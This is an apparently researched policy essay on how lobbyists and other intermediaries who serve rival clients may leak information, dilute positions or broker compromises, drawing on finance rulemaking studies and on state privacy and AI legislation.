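Some of the best evidence on how intermediaries carry technical arguments to government comes from finance. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required regulators to write more than 300 rules. The Federal Reserve publishes logs of who attended its meetings with outsiders about these rules. For *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, Libgober and Carpenter collected the logs of 905 meetings up to 2018 and checked the attendees' names against lobbying registers and professional databases.

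The logs listed 6,155 people, only 953 of whom matched registered lobbyists. For comparison, 4,516 registered lobbyists had reported working on the Dodd-Frank Act or an earlier version of it in Congress. The gap exists partly because the disclosure law exempts comment letters and many communications that respond to official notices. Some attendees were bank employees who would not think of themselves as lobbyists, so the number of unregistered lobbyists is uncertain.

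Law firms attended 209 meetings and bankers' associations 178. One firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, attended 51, more than the American Bankers Association. Its senior partner, Rodgin Cohen, appeared more often than any other private individual, and representatives of Goldman Sachs attended almost half of his meetings. Cohen had registered as a lobbyist for several years up to 2004 but was not registered when these meetings took place, and Libgober and Carpenter presume that he followed the law.

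Libgober and Carpenter offer several reasons why regulators listen to specialist lawyers. One is that regulators need information from banks but have trouble trusting it. The lawyers can vouch for what a bank says because they work in a small professional world where a reputation for dishonesty would hurt them. They also know which proposals would survive in court. And since companies rely on their lawyers to explain new rules, a regulator who wants compliance has a reason to hear the lawyers' views beforehand. These explanations are plausible, but Libgober and Carpenter did not test whether the information was accurate.

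Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used share prices to look for benefits from meeting with the Federal Reserve or sending it comments. He compared companies that had done either with similar competitors that had not, tracking their shares in the minutes and hours after each announcement. Companies that met officials before a rule was proposed gained tens of billions of dollars more than expected. Their gains relative to their closest competitors were smaller, but still positive. Companies that only sent comments on a proposed rule did about as well as their closest competitors. An earlier paper, Libgober and Carpenter (2018), *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used a similar method to study comment letters.

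Libgober also compared the requests in comment letters with the text of the rules. Concessions were common, and companies' shares tended to rise more where regulators had made them. He thinks meetings may be worth more because they reach senior officials early, when more is still undecided. But he cautions that companies may have asked for meetings about rules that were likely to help them anyway, and that share prices cannot show whether officials responded to good information or to pressure.

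One of his examples resembles the dispute over who counts as an AI "developer". The Federal Reserve had to define a "debit card network", and Visa and Mastercard wanted the definition to cover newer competitors such as PayPal, which would then face the same price limits. The Federal Reserve left the newer companies out. A definition that looks technical can decide which of two rivals gains. A firm that advised both sides in this dispute would have had clients who wanted opposite wording.

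The research shows that a few shared intermediaries can become an industry's main voice, but the bank lawyers mostly served clients with similar interests, so it does not show what happens when intermediaries speak for opponents. It also gives some reason to worry about dominant payers, because Libgober and Carpenter believe that the leading lawyers are available only to clients who buy a great deal of other legal work. They estimate that banks' legal spending related to this advocacy was 2.5 to 20 times the $54 million that banks reported spending on lobbying in 2019. The range is wide because the accounts do not separate advocacy from other legal work.

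### Leaks between rival clients

A lobbyist who works for two rivals may learn each one's costs, technical problems and fallback position. During the 2008 crisis, according to Libgober and Carpenter, Cohen worked on the closure of Lehman Brothers and then represented Barclays, which bought Lehman's brokerage business. He had clearly learned about the business from both sides, though Libgober and Carpenter do not suggest that he misused any information.

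D.C.'s Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal a client's confidences and secrets, use them against the client, or use them for someone else's benefit. A lobbyist who is not a lawyer normally has duties under her contract and the general law of agency, which also restricts the use of a client's confidential information. In both cases, the client can respond to a leak only after finding out about it.

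A lobbyist can use a client's secret in ways that are almost impossible to detect. Suppose a developer tells its lobbyist that it would accept outside audits if it had to. She also advises a safety group, and when the group asks whether to give up on audits, she tells it to wait another month. She has not revealed the developer's secret, but it may have shaped her advice, and even she cannot be sure that it didn't.

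A firm can try to stop information from passing between two opposing clients by giving them separate teams, restricting access to their files and forbidding the teams to discuss the work. American securities law requires brokerage firms to have written policies against the misuse of inside information. The Lobbying Disclosure Act has no equivalent requirement for lobbying firms. Internal barriers don't work when the same lobbyist serves both clients, and they are hard to maintain in a small firm when both clients hired it for the same partner's contacts.

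Other information spreads between clients legitimately. Libgober and Carpenter describe memos on new rules that law firms send only to their clients. A lawyer who attends a meeting for one bank may learn how officials read a rule, which can improve the firm's next memo to its other clients. Clients may accept this exchange because each gains from the others' meetings. An AI company might be less willing to accept it if the lawyer learned this from a question about the company's own product.

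Research on other professions suggests that companies fear leaks. In a 2010 paper, *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist found that large companies tended to avoid sharing an investment bank with direct competitors. In 2015, Daniel Aobdia found a similar reluctance to share auditors, especially among companies with more valuable secrets. This reluctance doesn't show that leaks happen often.

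In a 2016 study of mergers, Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues came closer to finding evidence of actual leaks. Buyers tended to pay a lower premium when they had the same auditor as the target. Information about the target may have reached the buyer, but these deals may also have differed from others in other ways.

Lobbying clients can protect their secrets more easily than audit clients, because they can choose what to tell their lobbyist. A developer that shares a lobbyist with a critic might not tell the lobbyist about its failed safety tests or its true compliance costs. This would keep the information from the critic, but the lobbyist could not pass it to lawmakers either. Fear of leaks could therefore remove much of the benefit that lawmakers might get from a lobbyist who knows both sides.

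### Technical information about AI

Very little is known about how much technical information shared intermediaries pass to lawmakers working on AI. Ordinary lobbying reports do not record what a lobbyist said about a model's abilities, or to whom. Known cases do not reveal this either. For example, Holland & Knight worked for both the Center for Humane Technology and Waymo, but that does not show that its lobbyists used what they learned from one client when speaking for the other.

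The models suggest that lawmakers should trust a shared lobbyist more on facts they can check. Lawmakers can easily compare her claim that a test takes three weeks with an independent laboratory's experience, but they would find it much harder to check a claim that a rule would drive research abroad, which her clients may have strong reasons to want them to believe. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports and outside verification could make some claims easier to check.

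If the Commerce Department had to write detailed rules under the act, researchers could study the process as Libgober studied the Federal Reserve. They would need published meeting logs that named the clients as well as the lobbyists. Share prices would help only with publicly traded companies, but comment letters would also cover private developers and safety groups. Researchers could check whether opposing clients who shared a lobbyist omitted technical facts damaging to each other from their letters more often than clients with separate lobbyists did.

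## How positions are softened on the way to lawmakers

A lobbyist can weaken a client's case without leaking any secrets, by asking lawmakers for less than the client wants or by asking half-heartedly. Dilution occurs when an intermediary weakens a client's position beyond any concession the client chose. One form is punch-pulling, which means arguing less hard for one client to avoid harming another. Lawyer-lobbyists need consent to do this, but most other American lobbyists do not.

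### Why clients cannot judge effort

A client can read the law Congress passes, but it cannot see the law that would have passed if its lobbyist had worked harder. For example, if a safety group wants yearly outside audits of frontier models and the final bill requires one every three years, the lobbyist may tell the group that nothing better was available. Stephenson and Jackson accept that such claims are often true, but the group has no good way to spot the false ones. The group would not learn much more from a win, since it might have won without the lobbyist or got more with a different one.

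Clients can try to protect themselves by monitoring the lobbyist, paying by results or taking their business elsewhere. But monitoring is expensive, most jurisdictions ban success fees for lobbying, and a client deciding whether to renew a contract can judge only by the same ambiguous results. It helps that many lobbyists share their clients' aims. Stephenson and Jackson mention environmental lobbyists, who often give up better-paid work to do the job.

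Stephenson and Jackson expect the agency problem to be worse with contract lobbyists than with in-house ones. Jack Beermann, who reviewed their essay for the online journal Jotwell, found this counter-intuitive but offered a reason for it. An in-house lobbyist who loses her job has to replace her whole income, while a contract lobbyist who loses a client still has the others. The limited evidence does not support this expectation. The political scientist Rogan Kersh found that lobbyists' freedom of action depended on the individual, not on whether they worked in-house or for hire. If he is right, a client cannot solve the problem just by employing its lobbyist in-house.

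### What else a lobbyist wants

Stephenson and Jackson write that a lobbyist's interests can differ from her client's because of her pay, the value of her expertise and reputation, her political views, and her relations with other lobbyists.

A lobbyist's pay seldom rises in proportion to the client's gains. An extra week on a definition might save a chip maker millions but earn her nothing beyond the usual retainer, so she has a reason to stop early. She also has a reason to favour work the client can see, such as a meeting with a senator, over slower work with committee staff. But if a prominent campaign would build her reputation, she may do more work than the client would choose to pay for.

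A lobbyist's expertise and contacts are worth most under the system she already knows. If she has spent ten years getting to know the Commerce Department, a bill that gave AI oversight to a new agency could hurt her business, even if the change suited her client.

Some lobbyists took up the work because they believe in a cause, which may not match a client's interests exactly. Many used to work for the offices they now lobby, or hope to return to government, and may see a dispute much as officials do.

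Stephenson and Jackson illustrate the influence of a lobbyist's colleagues with an imagined client that has little to gain from earmarks, the sums that Congress reserves for particular projects. The client might benefit from a ban on earmarks, but its lobbyist may never suggest one because it would anger other lobbyists whose help she will need later.

Lobbyists can soften a client's position without acting in bad faith. Stephenson and Jackson think that deliberate betrayal is probably uncommon and that lobbyists, like other people, tend to believe that what suits them also suits the client. Their essay does not focus on lobbyists with opposing clients, who face a further pressure.

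### A rough calculation of the pressure from fees

Suppose a firm receives $50,000 a quarter from an AI developer and $10,000 from a safety group. The group wants an amendment that the developer dislikes but has not hired the firm to oppose. If pushing for the amendment raises the risk of losing the developer by 20 percentage points, the firm's expected loss is $10,000 a quarter, which equals the group's fee. Above 20 points, the firm would earn more by dropping the group than by pushing for its amendment.

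The threshold may be much lower, because a firm that holds back quietly can usually keep the group's fee too, losing it only if the group notices and leaves. If the chance of that is one in ten, holding back costs the firm $1,000 on average, and an added risk of 2 percentage points is enough to outweigh that cost.

| Chance that the group notices and leaves | Added risk of losing the developer above which holding back pays |
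|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 25% | 5 points |
| 10% | 2 points |

Reputation can reverse the result. If the group would tell other clients, and the firm would then lose another $100,000 of business, a one-in-ten chance of discovery carries an expected cost of $11,000, and the threshold rises to 22 points. With these invented figures, the firm's fear of what other clients would think protects the group far more than the group's own fee does.

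*Agency problems and interest representation* (Schiff, Seufer and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the agency problem affected what large Washington lobbying firms charged in 2012. *Agency issues with small lobby firms*, by Whitesell, Schiff and Lowery, all of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, reports that the 2015 study found strong support for the theory. But a client can overpay a lobbyist who argues its case faithfully, so prices alone cannot show that lobbyists dilute their clients' positions.

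### Lobbyists who shape what clients want

A lobbyist can dilute a client's position only if the client has one, and sometimes the lobbyist supplies it. Evans (2008) reports in *Corner Office Shelf* that Kersh interviewed lobbyists and spent several years following health policy advocates around Washington. Industry executives told Kersh that their priorities were whatever their lobbyists said they were. Stephenson and Jackson also cite his finding that many lobbyists spent more time explaining issues to clients than taking instructions from them. A lobbyist could win more business by getting a client to care about a new issue than by finishing one assignment and waiting for the next.

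*Lobbying the Client* (2021), based on interviews with corporate lobbyists and observation of their work, describes intermediaries who "shape, adapt and even invent their clients' agendas". How independently they dared to act depended partly on how long they had worked in politics and how strong their convictions were.

Many clients are new to AI and have no position on it yet. A hospital chain with no opinion on preemption might adopt its lobbyist's, and if she also works for a developer, that opinion may suit the developer. The developer would then gain an ally or avoid an opponent, even though the hospital had no earlier position to weaken. A researcher who compared the hospital's stated position with the lobbyist's requests would find no gap.

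### Lloyd Cutler and the car makers

In the 1960s, Lloyd Cutler advised American car makers to accept federal pollution standards in order to preempt state ones. The case is hard to classify. To outsiders, the companies appeared to have softened their position.

This was not dilution as defined above, because the companies agreed to change course. But they relied on his advice when they agreed, so it matters whether the advice was good.

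The companies gave up a position they were likely to lose anyway. States were already acting, so the companies could no longer expect to avoid regulation altogether. Their realistic choice was between one federal standard and a growing number of state ones, and a manufacturer that sells the same car across the country has an obvious reason to prefer a single standard.

But Cutler practised law in Washington, where a federal statute creates work for lawyers. Stephenson and Jackson argue that lobbyists who specialise in the federal government may oppose giving power to the states even when their clients would gain. They cite a 2002 article in which Michael Greve suggested that this might explain why both businesses and environmentalists favour federal permit schemes over state ones. Still, Cutler's advice may have been correct and served his clients' interests as well as his own.

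Congress preempted state emission standards for new cars in 1967, with an exception for California, and in 1970 it made the federal standards much stricter. The companies may have regretted the bargain, but nobody knows what the states would have done without it, so these later events do not settle the question.

Some lawyers would have considered this kind of advice the best part of their job. *Lawyers and the Structure of Influence in Washington* (Nelson, Heinz and colleagues, 1988) quotes Charles Horsky, a leading partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, who in 1952 described the Washington lawyer as an interpreter between government and private interests who also tries to settle conflicts between them. On this view, a lawyer who talks a client out of an extreme demand is doing the public a service.

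Nelson and colleagues examined that idea using interviews with nearly 800 people who represented clients on agriculture, energy, health and labour policy. They concluded that Washington lawyers occupied a specialised niche, which gave them some independence from their clients but sharply limited their influence on policy. They thought the lawyers might be independent because many had worked in government, their clients were often far away, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans among law-firm attorneys by 47% to 25%. The popular image of the powerful Washington attorney came from a few famous lawyers, most of whom had made their reputations in public office.

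A lobbyist who advises an AI developer today to accept incident reporting in return for federal preemption of state laws is giving advice much like Cutler's. The developer might ask whether she recommends this partly because her best contacts are in Washington rather than Sacramento.

### Keeping lawmakers happy

Lobbyists may also soften a client's position to protect a valuable relationship with a legislator. A committee chair who needs business support for a compromise may ask a friendly lobbyist to provide it. The lobbyist can then change her client's position and persuade the client afterwards that it was wise to do so.

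Holyoke (2022), in *Our lobbyists don't always advocate for what we want them to*, tried to measure how often this happens. He used records of whether lobbyists for 16,372 organisations supported or opposed 8,340 bills in Congress between 2007 and 2016. He used information about each organisation and bill to estimate whether the people the lobbyist represented would want the bill to pass, then compared that estimate with the position the lobbyist took.

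The two conflicted in about 15% of cases. In 11%, lobbyists supported bills they should have opposed, and in 4% they opposed bills they should have supported. The mismatches tended to occur during committee and floor debates, when bills are easiest to change and sponsors most need allies. This timing fits Holyoke's explanation. So does the fact that unwarranted support was more common than unwarranted opposition, because a sponsor short of votes mainly wants endorsements.

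The true rate of dilution could be lower than 15%. Holyoke had to estimate what clients wanted, and some clients may have knowingly accepted a bill they disliked in exchange for something else. Clients also make such trades during committee and floor debates, so we cannot tell from the timing whether a lobbyist was disloyal or the client bargained.

The true rate of unfaithful representation could also be higher than 15%, because the method misses lobbyists who hold back. It counts a lobbyist as faithful if she registers her client's opposition to a bill and then never mentions it again. The 15% figure also combines in-house and outside lobbyists, so it does not show whether those with opposing clients represent them less faithfully.

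Trade associations have a similar problem among their own members. Holyoke explains in *Lobbyists and Organization Management* that lobbyists sometimes favour some members over others, or compromise the interests of all of them. An AI trade group might endorse a bill that its largest members can accept, and the smaller ones might not learn of the compromise until it is announced publicly.

### Four predicted effects on policy

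Stephenson and Jackson suggest four ways agency problems could change policy. They call these hypotheses "admittedly speculative" because they derived them from theory and from disputable assumptions about lobbyists.

One prediction is that small groups whose members want the same thing will gain an advantage over large, mixed ones. They are already easier to organise, and they can also watch their lobbyists more closely. A large developer has policy staff who can read every draft, while an association of 5,000 illustrators may depend on one overworked director. The advantage does not always go to business, since a safety group with one funder and a clear goal may supervise its lobbyist better than a chamber of commerce whose members include both developers and publishers.

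Stephenson and Jackson also expect a stronger bias towards the status quo. Blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, so a lobbyist who wants visible victories will tend to warn clients about threats and play down opportunities. Some of these victories harm the client. In early 2007 the Mortgage Bankers Association defended adjustable-rate mortgages against regulators worried about lending standards. Industry lobbying weakened the regulators' efforts for a while, but then the housing market collapsed and the association's members suffered badly.

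If lobbyists prefer blocking bills to passing them, that bias could help an AI safety group on one issue and hurt it on another. The group needs a new federal law to make developers report incidents, but it only has to stop a bill to prevent preemption of state AI laws. Its lobbyist may therefore work harder against preemption than for incident reporting, regardless of which matters more to the group.

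Vague laws are a related result, because they let lobbyists on every side avoid an obvious defeat. A clause that preserves state AI laws "more protective" than the federal one would let a developer's lobbyist and a state coalition's lobbyist both report success if nobody asked who decides which laws qualify. Legislators have their own reasons for liking such wording, but Stephenson and Jackson argue that clients would object more often if their lobbyists explained the problem.

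They also predict that Congress will leave too many decisions to agencies, because delegation postpones a possible defeat and creates more work for lobbyists who know the agency. Their example is a 1999 banking law that did not settle how far the Securities and Exchange Commission should oversee banks' dealings in securities. The agencies failed to agree on final rules for seven years, until Congress gave them a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would similarly leave a new Commerce Department official to license the outside bodies that verify developers' work, which could bring years of business to lobbyists who know the department.

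Congress may have better reasons to delegate, such as its own lack of technical knowledge. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), a review of research on the subject, describes how legislatures take expected lobbying into account when they decide whether to delegate, and how the way they delegate affects how groups lobby. An AI bill that leaves a lot to an agency is therefore weak evidence that lobbyists were disloyal.

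The last prediction is that lobbyists will oppose changes to the policymaking process that would make their contacts and knowledge less valuable. They might resist merging two agencies or moving decisions between Washington and the states. For AI, this suggests that federal lobbyists will support preemption, and state lobbyists will oppose it, more strongly than their clients would if fully informed.

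Stephenson and Jackson's most suggestive example of this last effect is the opposition to a council that the Treasury proposed in 1997 to settle disputes between financial regulators. Nearly every financial lobbying group argued that the council would hurt its own clients, although many of those clients had opposite interests. Stephenson and Jackson doubt that the groups could all have been right, and suspect that the lobbyists were reflexively avoiding an unfamiliar system. They may be correct, but a clumsy council could also have hurt all of their clients.

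### Most attempts at change fail anyway

When a client's amendment fails, a disloyal lobbyist is rarely the most likely explanation. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They tracked the issues for about four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Little happened on most of the issues, and one of the best single predictors of success was defending the existing policy.

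This looks like Stephenson and Jackson's status quo bias, but it does not confirm their explanation, because many bills die from opposition or lack of attention. Baumgartner and colleagues also chose their issues by asking in-house lobbyists what they were working on, because they feared lobbyists for hire would not talk without their clients' permission. A researcher would have to show that clients with contract lobbyists, or with lobbyists who also served their opponents, failed more often than similar clients without them before blaming the agency problem.

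The high failure rate also makes dilution hard to detect. If a diligent lobbyist would win 10% of her amendments and one who holds back would win 6%, the client of the second loses four in every ten victories it could have had. But the diligent lobbyist would still fail 90% of the time and the other 94%, so a single defeat is weak evidence of holding back. A client that initially saw a 50% chance that its lobbyist was holding back should raise that estimate to only 51% after one defeat, and to about 61% after ten in a row. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need roughly 700 comparable amendments from each kind of lobbyist to have a good chance of detecting the difference, far more than the number of AI amendments Congress considers in a year.

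### What AI policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines a somewhat different topic, regulatory capture, defined there as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. In 15 interviews, experts said companies steered which problems policymakers discussed, and in 13 they cited direct advocacy by companies and trade associations. The majority feared capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

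The interviews do not show whether lobbyists weaken their clients' positions. Wei and colleagues counted hired lobbyists as part of the industry and interviewed no one then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. One think-tank leader raised a related concern, that some companies might sincerely support regulation but others with more selfish aims could distort or co-opt their positions.

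Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This makes it harder to tell whether a lobbyist has softened a client's position, because a lobbyist who asks for a weaker bill than the client publicly supports may be following the client's instructions.

The interviews took place in a very different political setting, before the EU's AI Act entered into force, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI.

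The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not foresee how important preemption would become. The paper lists poor federal rules that override state ones as a possible form of capture, under the heading of governance structures, but no interviewee thought the industry was then pursuing capture of that kind. The following year, preemption became a major fight in Congress. Whether a federal override would count as capture depends on whether it would harm the public, which the two sides dispute.

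### Records that would show dilution

To establish dilution in an AI case, a researcher would need records of several kinds:

- the client's instructions from before the lobbying began, such as a ranked list of demands
- what the lobbyist gave lawmakers, such as draft amendments, emails and notes of meetings
- messages showing whether the client agreed to a weaker position, and what the lobbyist had told it first
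- some evidence of her motive, such as a complaint from another client

If the safety group that wanted yearly audits wrote "yearly" in its instructions, its lobbyist wrote "periodic" in the draft, and the group first saw the change in the published bill, there would be strong evidence that the lobbyist weakened the group's position. If the group's director had written beforehand that "periodic" was acceptable, the group made the concession itself, perhaps as part of a negotiated deal. To show that the lobbyist also changed the law, a researcher would need evidence that yearly audits could have passed, such as a private count of committee votes.

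Lobbying disclosure reports don't show how a client's position was softened. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so most emails between lobbyists and congressional staff stay private. Federal agencies and state governments have to release some of their correspondence, which makes rulemaking and state bills easier to study. Lawsuits and official investigations occasionally expose clients' files. A client could publish its own files, but that would show its opponents what it was prepared to give up.

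The known cases of DLA Piper, Holland & Knight and Akin Gump do not meet this standard. The public evidence in each case shows whom the firm worked for, but little about what the clients asked for or what the lobbyists said on their behalf.

Better records would not resolve every case. Stephenson and Jackson point out that a client would usually notice, and could stop, a lobbyist who openly worked against it. In less clear cases, the lobbyist can often argue plausibly that she was serving the client, and the client may have accepted that argument at the time.

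## How intermediaries broker compromises on technology laws

Clients also trade away demands for something they want more. In the best-documented fights over American technology laws, legislators, governors and negotiators who openly belonged to one side arranged most of these trades, although an intermediary who already talks to both sides seems well placed to do so.

### How a broker makes a deal

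A broker first has to learn what each side would accept, which is usually less than it demands in public. Suppose a bill would give companies time to fix a violation before being fined. A developer asks for 120 days, and a consumer group says there should be no grace period. Privately, the developer would support the bill if it got at least 20 days, and the group could tolerate up to 80. Neither will tell the other its limit, because the other side would then hold out for exactly that. If both confide in the same broker, she knows that they would accept any period between 20 and 80 days.

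She then carries offers, often as questions. She might ask the developer whether it would consider 50 days if the group stopped asking for a right to sue. The developer can explore the idea without conceding anything, and if it says no, the group need never hear about it. Adding a second issue helps when the limits don't overlap. If the developer needed at least 100 days, the group might still accept that in exchange for plainer notices to consumers, which the developer could easily provide.

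Someone also has to draft the agreement, and its wording settles points that the talks left open, such as whether the 50 days run from the violation or from the attorney general's first letter. The negotiators then have to win the support of the companies, members and legislators who did not take part in the talks.

The broker's own interests can affect the result. Both sides would accept either 25 or 75 days. A broker who gets most of her income from the developer has a reason to propose 75, and the group might agree without learning that the developer would have accepted 25.

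### Looking for brokers in Washington

Charles Horsky's ideal Washington lawyer settled conflicts between government and private interests, and would need to know people on every side to do so. *The Hollow Core* (1993), an American Bar Foundation study by John Heinz and three colleagues, tested whether such people existed. The researchers interviewed more than 300 interest groups, 800 lobbyists and 300 government officials about agriculture, energy, health and labour policy. The same project produced Nelson and colleagues' findings about Washington lawyers.

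Heinz and his colleagues asked organisations who represented them, then asked those representatives about their work and contacts. For each of four fields, they mapped the most prominent representatives, placing people near each other if they shared contacts. The centre of each map, where brokers between hostile camps should have appeared, was almost empty because representatives dealt mainly with their allies. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies corporate power, contrasts this "hollow core" with the "inner circle" that other scholars had expected to find.

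The interviews date from the early 1980s, and lobbying has changed a lot since. The maps also recorded regular contact, so they could miss a lobbyist who speaks to an opponent only twice, just when a deal becomes possible. They covered only private representatives, so a committee chair who called both sides into her office would not have appeared in the middle.

Political scientists who include public bodies in their searches have found brokers. Paul Sabatier's "advocacy coalition framework" describes policy fields as long contests between coalitions with different beliefs, and calls those who try to limit the conflict and find a compromise "policy brokers". In *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously* (2012), Karin Ingold and Frédéric Varone identified such brokers in Swiss climate policy, where one coalition put the environment first and the other the economy. In *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994),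 Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould studied American health policy, one of the fields covered in *The Hollow Core*. They found that government bodies could gain influence by linking separate groups, but that some kinds of brokerage helped only the bodies that took no public position.

These results are compatible with *The Hollow Core*, because a government agency has its own authority and no client to lose, so it can broker in a way that a hired lobbyist cannot. Brokerage also depends on political institutions. Swiss opponents of a new law can force a referendum by collecting enough signatures, so the majority has a reason to settle with them beforehand. In Congress, a client that likes the existing law can often wait for a bill that would change it to die. Brokerage should therefore be more common where doing nothing would hurt both sides.

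### Andrew Kingman and the state privacy laws

State laws on personal data are the closest precedent for state AI laws, and some of the same people worked on both. Nearly 20 states have passed a broad privacy law since California did in 2018. *Laboratories of Capture*, a 2026 report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for Issue One, examined lobbying records, hearings and bills in seven states.

Most of these laws resemble one that Virginia passed in 2021. A contract lobbyist for Amazon wrote the text and gave it to the sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden. Amazon paid the lobbyist's firm $144,000 over two years. Only the attorney general can enforce the Virginia law, so consumers cannot sue under it. The lobbyist drafted the text for one client, and there is no sign that he carried offers to an opponent.

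Andrew Kingman's work as a lawyer for the State Privacy and Security Coalition was closer to brokerage. The coalition's members include Amazon, Google, Meta and the cable company Comcast, as well as the trade groups NetChoice and TechNet. A negotiator for such a mixed group has to find terms its members can all accept before offering anything to a legislator.

In Connecticut, Senator Bob Duff introduced a privacy bill in 2020 that would have let consumers sue. It failed, as did a revised version in 2021. Senator James Maroney got a weaker bill passed in 2022 and acknowledged that its final wording was a compromise shaped in conversation with Kingman. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said that his organisation supported it only to stop an even weaker one. The coalition reported spending $4,056 on lobbying in Connecticut in 2021 and 2022, while Google spent $133,456. Kingman's influence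 evidently did not depend on a large coalition budget, though the coalition's members were also paying for separate lobbying.

Kingman represented only one side in these talks. Maroney had to decide how much to concede, and the consumer groups had to judge the result for themselves. Legislators may not always see so clearly whom a lobbyist represents. In Utah, a sponsor introduced another of the coalition's lobbyists, Anton van Seventer, as counsel, and van Seventer described the coalition as an "in-the-weeds advisor" on state privacy laws. A listener who knew nothing else about him might have taken him for an impartial expert.

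Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, wanted to copy Connecticut's law in 2023. According to Zeng and colleagues, Kingman praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged Zolnikov to abandon the Connecticut model, then advocated the same model in Maryland three months later. Zolnikov noticed the inconsistency. He never met the national lobbyists, who sent "technical" changes by email and phone, often at the last minute, but he resisted the largest ones.

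In 2022 the news site The Markup counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that worked for large technology companies and their allied groups in 31 states. The count does not measure how many of them drafted text or negotiated. In Maine, a 2024 privacy bill by Representative Maggie O'Neil generated 256 lobbying reports, more than the state budget did. A lobbyist for Meta and another for Charter Communications helped draft a rival bill.

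### Workable rules or weaker rules

The industry's case for a common template is partly about cost. If two states protect people equally well but define "sensitive data" differently, a company that operates in both has to do much of its compliance work twice. Kingman told Maine's legislators that a "clear state privacy template" already covered nearly 25% of the US population, and that O'Neil's bill would isolate the state's economy. Trade groups also say they help legislators pass workable and constitutional laws, according to Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*. That claim has some force, since courts have blocked many state laws on social media, though they did so in lawsuits brought by NetChoice, one of the trade groups.

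Critics reply that states could adopt strict rules as uniformly as lenient ones. Zeng and colleagues argue that the industry wants uniform laws that don't allow private lawsuits or set firm limits on data collection. The Montana episode supports this argument, because a lobbyist whose main concern was consistency would have welcomed another state copying Connecticut. Critics also point to the imbalance in expertise. In some legislatures a single aide has to analyse hundreds of bills in a session, so anyone who brings a finished draft has a large advantage.

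The intermediaries' effect on the laws is harder to determine. Issue One campaigns for stronger rules, and its comparisons of lobbying budgets cannot show what would have passed otherwise. Maroney's and Zolnikov's accounts are better evidence because both men took part in the talks. Without the 2022 compromise, Connecticut might have passed no law at all, since the stronger bills had failed twice. But those bills failed after strong opposition from the industry that Kingman represented, so the compromise was necessary only because of that opposition.

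### The convener of the multistate group

Maroney had led a group of legislators from several states that tried to harmonise privacy laws, and he did the same for AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, convened the AI group, which began meeting in 2023. By October 2024 it included more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the forum (2024). Maroney chaired the steering committee, whose members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione.

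The Forum called itself a "neutral facilitator". It supported the meetings, some open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff. The steering committee chose the topics. The lawmakers planned to publish draft model bills and collect comments. In an open letter published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, they stressed that one member's draft did not mean anyone else endorsed it. The Forum said it had no part in Capriglione's Texas bill, which he developed with a conservative think tank.

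Some of the most influential text came from employees of Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff. The company sent Maroney a model bill, and one of its executives presented its ideas to the multistate group in March 2024. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found language closely resembling the model in bills from six states, including Connecticut, where parts matched almost word for word. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, two of the six states.

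One borrowed clause limited the rules to AI tools designed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Workday argued that the law should distinguish tools that make decisions from tools that advise a well-informed person. Its critics answered that an employer could avoid the law by claiming that a manager made the final decision, and that nobody could check this claim without independent audits. The ACLU (2026) has since used text-comparison software to trace wording in state AI bills to Workday's model bill and a rival one by a civil rights group. This method can show where a sentence came from, but not who persuaded a legislator to use it.

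Consumer advocates also had access to the group. The Consumer Federation of America reports in *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* that it criticised broad exemptions in three drafts and asked for a private right to sue.

The Forum's claim to impartiality drew opposing criticisms. Zeng and colleagues call it industry-backed, and note that Amazon had recommended the Forum to Marsden in Virginia and told him that Amazon funded it. Marsden introduced one of the Forum's staff to a committee as an expert who was not advocating for any industry, and mentioned "some corporate funding" but not Amazon. Opponents of AI regulation accused the Forum of promoting European-style rules. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants* describes how the institute's Adam Thierer publicly challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky,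 in January 2025.

Polonetsky replied that more than 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector and that no government grant had paid for the multistate work. His reply addressed the criticism about government money but gave critics of industry influence more evidence. In February 2025 the Forum withdrew from the group to protect its reputation as non-partisan, which suggests that a convener that depends on every side's goodwill can lose its position over bills it did not write. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy then took over as convener, according to the training company AI CERTs.

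### Four attempts at a deal in Colorado

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, and within weeks he, Rodriguez (the main sponsor) and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise it.

FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces Colorado's lobbying records on the bill, including clients' positions. One firm, Brandeberry McKenna, worked for two clients that opposed the bill, the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association, and for two that wanted to amend it, Uber and the Colorado Hospital Association. An amendment that satisfied the hospitals could have made the bill easier to pass, which the two clients that opposed it did not want. The records do not show whether that happened.

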